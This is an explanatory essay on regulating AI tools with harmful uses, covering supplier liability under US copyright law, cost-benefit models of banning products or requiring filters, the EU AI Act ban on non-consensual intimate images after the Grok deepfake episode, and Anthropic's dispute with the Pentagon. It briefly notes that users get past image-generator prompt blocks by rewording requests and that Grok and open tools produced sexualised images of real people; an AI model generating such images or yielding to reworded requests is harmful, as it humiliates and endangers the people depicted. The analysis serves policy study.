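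The choice of what to judge matters here as much as it did with Project Maven. NVIDIA's toolkit as a whole has far more lawful uses than a script that fetches one dataset. If other courts also judge components separately, a company will not be able to protect a harmful feature by putting it inside a useful product. This would help address the worry that someone could hide a nudification service among other image tools.

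Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests a bolder argument, that generative AI induces infringement because its goal is to produce text indistinguishable from an author's. The argument looks weak, because writing as well as a novelist is different from copying her novel. A plaintiff would need evidence that the company encouraged users to obtain protected text, such as advertisements offering free copies of bestsellers.

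*Cox* also does not directly apply to what an AI company does itself. MLex makes this point about a case in which authors object to Meta's own use of file-sharing software. With a chatbot, it is harder to say who made the copy, because the company's computers produce it when a user asks for one. If a court decides that the company did the copying, it will not need the law on suppliers.

### Copyright and bodily injury

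The reasons for the copyright rule apply only partly to products that help people injure one another. Copyright is a limited monopoly that Congress grants to encourage creative work. The judges in the Betamax case did not want film studios to extend that monopoly to machines they had not invented. A person's right not to be shot is not a monopoly, and enforcing it against a supplier would not give the victim control of someone else's market.

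The harm is also different, because money can compensate a record company for lost sales. In the Betamax case, the studios admitted that they had not yet suffered any actual harm. Copyright owners also have other remedies, while the villagers hunted by the militia have nothing comparable. Breyer noted in 2005 that the music industry had sued thousands of file sharers, that downloaders had fallen from about 35 million to 23 million in the year after the first suits, and that cheap legal services were drawing customers away from piracy.

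Thomas also based his ruling on the Copyright Act, which does not mention liability for other people's infringement. Under negligence law, for example, a court can hold a supplier liable for failing to take reasonable care, even if it intended no harm. The gun ruling is a poor guide to injuries in general, because a special statute bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the statute has an exception for manufacturers that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns and thereby cause the harm. Mexico had to bring its case within that exception, but someone injured with the help of AI software would not face that obstacle.

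The concern for lawful users does apply to image-editing software, since people who edit holiday photographs have as much interest in keeping their software as Betamax owners had in keeping their recorders. But that concern gives the supplier little excuse for serving a customer it knows is using the editor for abuse.

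## Two products compared: share of misuse and amount of harm

US copyright law protects the supplier of a tool with substantial lawful uses, unless the supplier encourages unlawful ones, and courts need not weigh the lawful uses against the harm. A legislator considering a ban on software that people use to hurt one another almost has to weigh them. The result depends on both the share and the number of harmful uses, which can support different conclusions.

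### Whether to allow each product

Suppose product A is a nudification app and product B is a general image editor. All the figures are invented.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| Harmful share | 95% | 0.01% |
| Harmful uses | 9,500 | 100,000 |
| Benign uses | 500 | 999,900,000 |

A ban on software whose principal purpose is harm would cover A and not B, although B enables more than ten times as many harmful uses. To see whether that is a mistake, let each benign use be worth 1 and let each harmful use cost h. If h is 100, one fake nude does as much harm as 100 ordinary edits do good. A product is worth allowing if the good outweighs the harm:

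A: 500 > 9,500h, so h must be below about 0.053

B: 999,900,000 > 100,000h, so h must be below 9,999

A is therefore worth allowing only if the harm from a fake nude is less than a nineteenth of the benefit from an ordinary edit, which is absurd. If h is between 0.053 and 9,999, the best policy is to ban A and allow B, as the purpose-based ban does.

These limits don't depend on the total number of uses. If s is the harmful share, a product is worth allowing when h is below (1 − s) ÷ s, so an app like A would fail just as badly with ten customers as with ten million.

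### Whether to require a safeguard

Suppose B's maker could add a filter that blocks 90 per cent of harmful uses but also, by mistake, 1 per cent of benign ones. It would block 90,000 harmful uses and 9,999,000 benign ones. The filter is worth adding if 90,000h is more than 9,999,000, so h must exceed about 111.

Some of the abusers the filter blocks will turn to another product. If 80 per cent of those blocked succeed elsewhere, the filter prevents only 18,000 harmful uses and is worthwhile only if h exceeds about 556. This assumes that all the honest users it blocks give up. If 80 per cent of them also find another editor, the loss to honest users shrinks by the same proportion and the limit returns to 111. An argument that counts abusers switching products should therefore count honest users switching too.

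Leaving substitution aside, the best policy for B depends on h as follows:

| Cost of a harmful use (h) | Best policy for B |
|---|---|
| Below 111 | Allow it without the filter |
| 111 to 9,999 | Allow it, and require the filter |
| 9,999 to about 99,000 | Allow it only with the filter |
| Above about 99,000 | Ban it |

Whether to allow a product is therefore a separate question from whether to require safeguards. If h is 1,000, B is well worth allowing even without a filter, but adding one gains another 80 million units of value a year. Banning A gains only about 9.5 million, so a legislator who bans A but doesn't require a filter on B misses most of the available benefit.

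The number of uses matters when a safeguard has a fixed cost. If the filter costs 5 million units to build, B's maker should still build it. A similar editor with a thousandth of the users would gain only about 80,000 units from it, so its maker should look for a cheaper safeguard.

A filter on B also makes the ban on A more effective. If all 9,500 abusive requests move from A to B, the ban prevents nothing when B is unfiltered, but only 950 of them succeed when B has the filter.

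### Douglas's procedure

This comparison is a simple form of expected-value reasoning. Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher, sets out a fuller procedure for assessing research that has good and bad uses in his chapter in Rappert and Selgelid. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option and combines them into possible states of the world. She then gives each state a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

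In Douglas's example, a scientist is deciding whether to investigate how the H1N1 flu virus could be made to spread through the air between people. He assumes that the research has a 50 per cent chance of producing a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of enabling a terrorist attack that kills 100,000.

| State of the world | Probability | Net lives saved | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
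| Vaccine, no attack | 0.475 | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The total is a net loss of 2,500 lives, so she should not do the research, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. If someone else might make the same discovery, doing nothing also carries risk, and she has to compare the expected values of both options. Allowing for abusers who would find another image editor is the same kind of adjustment.

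Douglas then asks how much of the procedure would survive several objections, without deciding whether they are right. One objection is that no single scale measures everything that matters. The scientist could count years of healthy life instead of deaths, but that would still omit the privacy people lose to security measures after an attack. In the software example, the difficulty is hidden in h, because there is no agreed way to compare a woman's humiliation with a better holiday photograph.

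Another objection is that the probabilities are often guesses. If B's harmful share were 0.1 per cent instead of 0.01, the filter would be worth adding once h exceeded about 11. Douglas responds to both problems by treating the result as an imperfect guide and departing from it when it omits something important. Rough figures are sometimes enough. If two legislators put h at 500 and 5,000 and ignore substitution, both should vote to allow B with a filter.

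People's estimates of harm are also biased, because they tend to exaggerate the likelihood of events they remember vividly and underestimate harms that affect large numbers of people. The second tendency could lead a legislator to be outraged by A and overlook the 100,000 harmful uses of B. Douglas replies that intuitive decisions are open to bias too, and that writing the estimates down may make the bias easier to notice and correct.

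The remaining objections are to expected value itself. Suppose a finding has a 50 per cent chance of a use that does 100 units of good and an independent 50 per cent chance of a use that does 100 units of harm. Publishing it has an expected value of zero, the same as not publishing, but also a one-in-four chance of a net harm of 100 units. A cautious person might reasonably refuse to publish. Such caution matters more for virus research than for image editing, where many small harms average out over a year.

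Expected value also ignores the agent's relation to the harm, such as whether she intends it or whether it depends on someone else's wrongdoing. Douglas suggests that people who care about this could give intended harms extra weight. Many philosophers object to weighing intentions at all, but the extra weight would change little here because A already fails without it. Counting A's harms double would lower its limit from 0.053 to 0.026.

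### Purpose as a proxy

Douglas also considers the objection that careful calculation takes too much time, money and expertise. He replies that the right decision can be the one with the highest expected value even if people should not try to calculate it each time. They may do better by following a simple rule. For example, regulators could do the calculations, and scientists could follow the rule of pursuing their goals unless a regulation forbids it.

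Douglas does not discuss purpose-based bans, but his reply suggests an indirect defence of them. A high share of the uses of software built to undress people is probably harmful, because few people have a harmless reason to use it. A court can establish the software's purpose from its advertisements, which is much easier than counting uses and measuring humiliation. The seller can predict the result before investing, and the authorities can act before anyone has used the product. On this defence, purpose matters only as evidence of likely harm, so the defence works even if a supplier's intentions are morally irrelevant.

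But a proxy is useful only to the extent that it matches what it stands for. Banning the phone tracker made for stalkers but used mostly by families, for example, would do more harm than good. Conversely, suppose a company makes face-swapping software for film studios, but 70 per cent of its uses are now fake nudes. The software is worth allowing only if h is below about 0.43, but a ban based on the maker's original purpose would not cover it even if h were higher.

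Purpose is also a poor guide when a single misuse could be catastrophic. A general-purpose biology model might be misused as rarely as B, once in 10,000 uses. It would still not be worth allowing without safeguards if the average misuse did more harm than the other 9,999 uses did good.

A product's stated purpose is least useful as a proxy when better evidence is easy to get. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can check a random sample of requests and estimate what share are harmful. A regulator who can obtain that estimate has little reason to rely on the stated purpose.

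### What incident records can measure

Public databases of AI incidents, which draw largely on news reports, appear to be another source for the harmful share. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three of these databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They mainly wanted to find out whether companies had warned investors about such harms, so they focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator.

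They also had a language model classify how people had used the system in each incident. Following written instructions, it first summarised what the provider presents the system as being for. It then coded the harm as "within purpose", "misuse" or "unclear":

- **Within purpose** means that someone used the system for what it is evidently for. This includes harm from its errors, bias or design.
- **Misuse** means that someone used it in a way that did not accord with that purpose, even if the system worked perfectly.
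- **Unclear** means that the records do not show how anyone used it.

Under these rules, a fake nude counts as intended use if it comes from a nudification app, but as misuse if it comes from a general editor. The instructions take the term "intended purpose" from the EU's AI Act, but tell the model not to judge whether misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not report what share of incidents fell into each group. Their closest figure is for the risk category "malicious actors and misuse", which accounts for 43 per cent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the 1,901. The share falls partly because many records of malicious use name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI. The victim of a deepfake scam, for example, may never learn which program the scammer used. Studying only incidents that can be traced to large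 companies therefore leaves out much of the misuse.

The category behind the 43 per cent covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. It includes the nudification app working as its seller intended, so even this figure does not measure misuse as the coding instructions define it. MIT's AI Incident Tracker has a similar limitation. It classes about half of reported incidents as intentionally caused, but a person can cause harm intentionally with a product built for it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents and traced most of them to how people used the system, though they warn that their data probably do not reflect how often such harms occur.

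None of these figures could fill in the harmful share for A or B. That share is harmful uses divided by all uses, and incident databases do not record the uses that went well. They also miss most of the harmful ones. The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × harmful share × share of harms reported

If the databases recorded one in 100 of A's harmful uses and one in 1,000 of B's, they would list 95 incidents for A and 100 for B. The two products would look about equally dangerous, although the share of uses that are harmful is 9,500 times as high for A, and B enables over ten times as many harmful uses.

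Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuing episode once, so a single fake nude and the weeks in which Grok's users made more than 20,000 sexualised images could each be one incident. Press coverage also distorts the counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that reports favour sudden events with legal consequences over private or gradual harm.

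A real case shows how far counts, shares and amounts can diverge. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when Americans sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
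| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The number of incidents rose sixfold, while the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds. More people were getting harmful answers even though the share of conversations that were harmful fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users and models to every chatbot.

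Deliberate misuse is harder to measure, because attackers hide their activity and their failed attempts go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell which way the trends were going. For sexual deepfakes, which are now common enough to show up in general population surveys, they recommend using those surveys and companies' own data instead of incident reports.

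## The European ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent

European legislators were already amending the AI Act when people began using Grok to digitally undress women in images on X at the end of 2025. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban on software built to make fake nudes would not have covered it. The ban that the EU passed has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers software built for that purpose and general-purpose software whose supplier fails to guard against that use.

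### What Grok allowed

Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users could ask it to change or remove a woman's clothes in a photograph posted on X, and it would post the result there. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that users made countless sexualised deepfakes this way, some of them of children. A joint statement on the problem by 61 authorities mentioned image generators built into social media in particular, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about genAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

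Davidson and colleagues' figure of 20,000 images turned out to be far too low. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The estimate for children therefore depends on about 100 pictures, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted people in swimwear and did not look at users' prompts, so its total probably includes some pictures that nobody objected to.

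The company first promised to suspend offenders, then limited image-making on X to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later it announced a block on editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It announced this block within three weeks, which suggests that it could have built one before the scandal.

### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence of that intent is the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. xAI offered Grok as a general assistant, so undressing people was not its intended purpose under this definition.

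The Act's term for what Grok's users did is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that does not accord with a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, foreseeable misuse does not by itself form part of a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

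Sellers could evade a definition based on their own documents, but the May guidelines make that harder. Wilson Sonsini reports that a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules with a broad disclaimer, and that the purpose of a general system may include any high-risk use its provider has not clearly excluded. Applying the same approach to fake nudes would make the word "intended" very broad, since it could cover uses a company simply forgot to rule out. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are also not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

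The Commission had already tried to deal with general-purpose systems in its guidelines on prohibited practices, which it published two days after the Act's first bans took effect (European Commission, 2025). It wrote that providers should not release general-purpose systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or that people are likely to use directly for a prohibited practice. It also wrote that providers should build in effective safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee, as far as this is feasible and proportionate, and forbid prohibited uses in their terms.

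That is a safeguard duty, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes that these guidelines were not binding either. They also covered only practices that the Act already prohibited, such as social scoring, and it did not yet prohibit making fake nudes when the Grok scandal began.

### From proposal to law

Members of the European Parliament started the campaign for a ban, according to Köver. They attached the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. National governments negotiated their own version of the package in the Council. By early March, 21 member states had commented on a second compromise draft (Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

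Parliament and Council reached a deal in May. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* summarises it as a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. The final text has conditions that make the ban much narrower than this summary. Without them, it would seem to cover any system capable of making such images, which would outlaw nearly every powerful image generator.

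Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Official Journal published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), and companies had until 2 December to adapt their products.

### The parts of the ban

The regulation adds two prohibited practices to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. Both points refer to any system that "generates or manipulates" such material, but a new paragraph, 5(1a), limits the ban to three situations.

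| Situation | Provision | What decides a case |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a system for the purpose | 5(1a)(a)(i) | Making the material "is the intended purpose of the AI system" |
| Supplying a system without adequate safeguards | 5(1a)(a)(ii) | The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the safeguards are not good enough |
| Using a system for the purpose | 5(1a)(b) | Someone uses it "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material" |

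The rule on safeguards applies only if the system can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". The word "reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can repeat. Regulators can also test for reproducibility themselves by entering ordinary requests and checking the output.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, narrow the ban further. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. The ban therefore does not cover a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, although such pictures were a large part of the public complaint about both Grok and Gemini. Many of the 3 million images in the campaign group's estimate would probably be lawful under this provision, even if they humiliated the women in them.

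Paragraph 5(1b) also excludes from the ban changes that do not expose more of someone's body or alter a sexual act, such as brightening a photograph that is already intimate. Recital 13 exempts police who make child abuse material for an investigation, and testers who check whether a system will produce it, if national law gives them a defence. This exemption covers only child abuse material, so a laboratory that wants fake nudes of adults to train a detector would need consenting volunteers or invented faces, which do not depict an identifiable person.

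The rule on users has a larger gap. It applies to a "deployer", although Stanciuc reports that it covers anyone who uses an app to make these images. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A schoolboy who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo for his own amusement is therefore a matter for criminal law, which varies between countries. In Germany, making such a deepfake was not yet an offence in itself when AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* appeared, although the justice ministry was drafting a bill. The duties on suppliers therefore matter more, because the AI Act can restrict what the schoolboy does only through the company whose software he uses.

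### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The Commission published draft guidelines on the new ban the day it took effect and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Like the earlier guidelines, they will help companies interpret the law without settling what it means. The regulation's own account of a reasonable safeguard is in recital 12, which lists measures for each stage of a product's life:

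- **Before release:** removing unsuitable pictures from the training data, and training the model to refuse.
- **During use:** checking prompts, and classifying and filtering finished images.
- **After release:** restricting who may use the system and how, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it.

A company does not have to adopt all of these measures, but those it adopts must be reasonable for the specific system, match the state of the art, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a company needs test results to show a regulator. The British offence treats similar safeguards only as a defence, which the accused must prove. In the EU text, missing safeguards are part of what makes the supply unlawful, and the burden of proof is not specified.

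The recital seems more lenient than the article, which requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material. A filter that stops 90 per cent of abusive requests greatly reduces the abuse, but few people would call it reliable. If the best filters available stop 99 per cent, a company using the weaker one has a poor case under either wording. The case is harder if no available filter stops more than 90 per cent, because the recital's "reasonable" favours letting the company continue, while the article's "reliably" favours making it switch off the feature. If the two cannot be reconciled, the article should prevail, because recitals guide interpretation and do not create rules.

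Safeguards must also withstand predictable attempts to get around them. OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a nude picture of someone, but Köver notes that users can evade the blocks. Rewording a request does not technically modify the system, so the provider has to plan for such tricks and correct the problem when someone discovers a new one. No filter can be perfect on the day of release, so much may depend on how quickly a company responds.

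The law sets no threshold for the share of uses that are harmful. An editor that people abuse once in a million uses has the same basic duty as one that they abuse once in ten, provided that anyone can reproduce the abuse. In the cost-benefit comparison of safeguards, by contrast, the number of honest uses a filter would inconvenience can decide whether it is worth adding. A regulator could consider that inconvenience under the word "reasonable", but the recital does not explicitly require it to.

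### An app, a chatbot and an open model

A typical nudification site is the easiest case. Köver describes one that offers a few free images to anyone with an email address and needs only an ordinary portrait. Its advertising makes its purpose obvious, so adding a filter for pictures of celebrities would not make it lawful. The seller might argue, as he could under US copyright law, that adults may want to use the site on their own photographs. Even then, under recital 12, a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A site that did this properly might be legal, though it would lose most of its current customers.

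Punishing the seller is harder. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense. Cutting off its access to customers may work better. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from reaching users.

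The rule on intended purpose does not cover a hosted chatbot such as Grok unless its maker advertises it for undressing people, but the rule on safeguards clearly does. After January 2026, no provider of an image generator can plausibly call this misuse unforeseeable. Because the company hosts the model, it can filter prompts and results, watch for accounts that keep trying, and fix a weakness for all users at once. If it does these things adequately, it can keep the product on the market. This is the main way its position differs from that of a nudification site, and from that of Cox, which US copyright law did not require to act on what it knew about its customers.

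Enforcement will also differ. National regulators will handle most apps. In Germany that means the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which Köver says has more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act. With some exceptions, though, the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems embedded in the largest platforms. Grok appears to meet both conditions, so the AI Office would probably handle a case against it.

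Openly released models are the hardest to fit into the law. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules, but not from its prohibitions. It also distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, so a file of weights may fall outside the ban until somebody adds an interface, though many developers release both together. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine of the most popular image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. The test dates from July, before the ban applied. A developer who offered one of those seven tools in the EU today would have trouble defending it, because the result was foreseeable and reproducible and required no modification.

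The outcome is less clear if the developer included safeguards and a user removed them. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs is surely a significant modification, so the original developer would not be responsible for the result. Deleting a separate filter might take only a few lines of code, which seems too minor to count. If regulators agree that it is too minor, developers of open models will have to rely on safeguards that are harder to remove, such as leaving nude pictures out of the training data. Recital 12 makes some allowance for these developers after release, because the corrections a provider must make depend partly on how it distributed the system. A developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can stop offering the faulty version and publish a better one.

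Köver writes that if someone strips out a system's safeguards and offers the result to others, the law treats the altered version as a new system for which that person is liable. Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 states this directly, but the ordinary rules lead to the same result, because that person is now supplying a system for making fake nudes. A person who modifies a model for private use is again outside the Act.

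### Objections from digital-rights groups and free-expression concerns

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated systems, supported the ban in principle. *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief by Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), called it an important step towards protecting victims and pointed out that intimate images made without consent discourage women from taking part in public life. But the brief also called for the law to spare legitimate uses, and warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by other people. As Köver summarises the argument, such liability would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

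The final text meets much of this objection. It covers only foreseeable and reproducible results, excuses developers when someone else makes a significant modification, and allows anyone to develop the technical ability to generate such images. Cost remains a concern, because a large company can pay people to attack its own model before release, while a volunteer who shares an image tool usually cannot. The "state of the art" standard is also expensive to meet if large companies set it, and the only relief for volunteers in Recital 12 is the statement that safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system. Still, the harm to victims is the same whatever the developer's budget, and a volunteer who cannot stop a tool from generating these images on request can choose not to publish it.

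AlgorithmWatch also argued that the European Commission should punish platforms faster and more consistently under existing law, and that legislators should consider compensation for victims. The new ban doesn't create a right to compensation, but it leaves national remedies in place. The Commission says individuals can complain to regulators or go directly to court.

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, was concerned about the rest of the package. The deal kept a public register in which providers must list systems they have decided are not high-risk, but reduced the information they must upload. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that this will make it hard for outsiders to track AI across the member states. The legislators answer in recital 22 that providers must still document their reasoning and show it to regulators on request. That is adequate if regulators ask,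 but it does less for journalists and campaigners, who exposed many of the problems in these cases before any regulator did. A law that relies on a provider's account of its system's purpose works better when the public can read that account, although the register would not have revealed Grok's fake nudes.

One objection is that companies facing such large fines will restrict free expression by blocking much more than the law requires. The legislators anticipated this objection, and in Recital 14 they describe the ban as a justified and closely tailored interference with free expression, because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented and requires only reasonable measures from general-purpose suppliers. Recital 12 protects cartoons, nude art that does not realistically show an identifiable person, virtual clothes-fitting, and medical images.

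These exceptions protect most art and satire, but not all. A satirist may draw a prime minister as the emperor with no clothes, but the ban applies if the satirist uses AI to make the same joke with a photorealistic body. Under recital 12, it doesn't matter how unrealistic the setting is. This seems a small loss, because the cartoon makes the same point.

Consent is a more serious problem for general tools because a chatbot cannot easily tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph is the user, a consenting partner or a stranger. The easiest way to comply is to refuse every request for a realistic nude of a recognisable person, even when users want pictures of themselves. Some adults will therefore lose a lawful use of general tools. They could turn to a specialist service that checks consent, if the law still allows such services to operate.

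### Does the safeguard duty rescue the purpose test or replace it?

If the EU had passed only the purpose rule, Grok would have escaped, and sellers of nudification apps would have had a good reason to relabel their products as photo editors. The safeguard rule fixes the purpose test's worst weakness by removing the benefit of relabelling. A seller who admits what his app is for breaks the purpose rule, while one who calls it a general editor must add safeguards that would make it useless to his customers. SWGfL's complaint about relabelling under the British plan therefore has little force against this law.

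If the EU had passed only the safeguard rule, it would still cover nearly every nudification app, because an app that undresses anyone on request produces a foreseeable and reproducible result and has no safeguards against it. The purpose rule adds only a few cases, such as an app too unreliable for its results to count as reproducible. It mainly saves regulators work, because a regulator who has an app's advertisements doesn't need to test the software or argue about the state of the art.

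For suppliers, the scope of the ban now depends largely on safeguards rather than purpose. The maximum fine is the same under both rules, but the AI Act lets authorities consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent when they set the amount. They can therefore fine the app's seller, whose business depends on fake nudes, more than the careless maker of an editing tool. For professional users, the ban still depends entirely on purpose. Someone who uses a poorly protected system for lawful work has not broken the ban, even if the system accidentally produces a nude.

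The law also shows that legislators can keep a ban without outlawing general-purpose systems, because it permits those systems on a condition. But this solution may not transfer well to other harms. A filter can recognise a nude picture from the picture itself, and a company can usually refuse all such pictures of real people without much loss to anyone. Software that detects people in video gives the militia and the shopkeeper the same output, a box around each person. A filter on that output can't distinguish the two users, so a safeguard duty for the software would have to concern who the customers are and what they plan to do.

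## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

When a filter can't separate harmful uses from harmless ones, suppliers usually restrict their customers' uses by contract. Anthropic let the US military use its general-purpose language model, Claude, for a wide range of work with two exceptions, and the Pentagon demanded that it drop them. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded it as a security risk under two laws. One federal court has struck down the exclusion under the first law, and another has upheld it under the second.

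Claude would easily pass the principal-purpose test in Google's abandoned 2018 clause. Anthropic's restrictions avoid that test by limiting the customer instead of the product, but purpose still matters because "surveillance" describes what the customer is trying to do. The parties now have to agree on the purpose of each task, and the customer knows much more about the task than the supplier does.

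### The work Anthropic accepted and the two uses it refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's terms, which neither side disputed. By January 2026 they allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. They had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Open Magazine's *The Claude War* says the second ban covers weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

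These terms permit much that Google's clause would have forbidden, such as finding people for an officer to attack, because a weapon isn't autonomous if the officer makes the decision. Claude is one of the models in today's Maven system. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says humans make the final decisions. How meaningful those decisions are depends partly on the pace. At the 5,000 targets a day that an official described to Manson, one officer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. A ban on autonomous warfare needs a minimum standard of review, or it will permit officers to approve targets without checking them.

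Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The reliability objection should lapse once a model is good enough, which the Pentagon can test for itself, but the objection that the law is out of date would remain however well Claude worked.

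### From contract talks to exclusion

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them, but not the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. The emails, which became public in the summer, stayed polite, and the two men exchanged draft clauses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that the real dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing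 the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful use.

Both sides hardened their positions in public. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies.

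Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

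The next day, at 3.47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The supporting paperwork was dated after the announcement, with Michael's four-page risk memo dated 2 March and the formal designation signed by Hegseth on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

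On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Accounts differ on how far the phase-out went. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government, arguing against a permanent injunction in California, said Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

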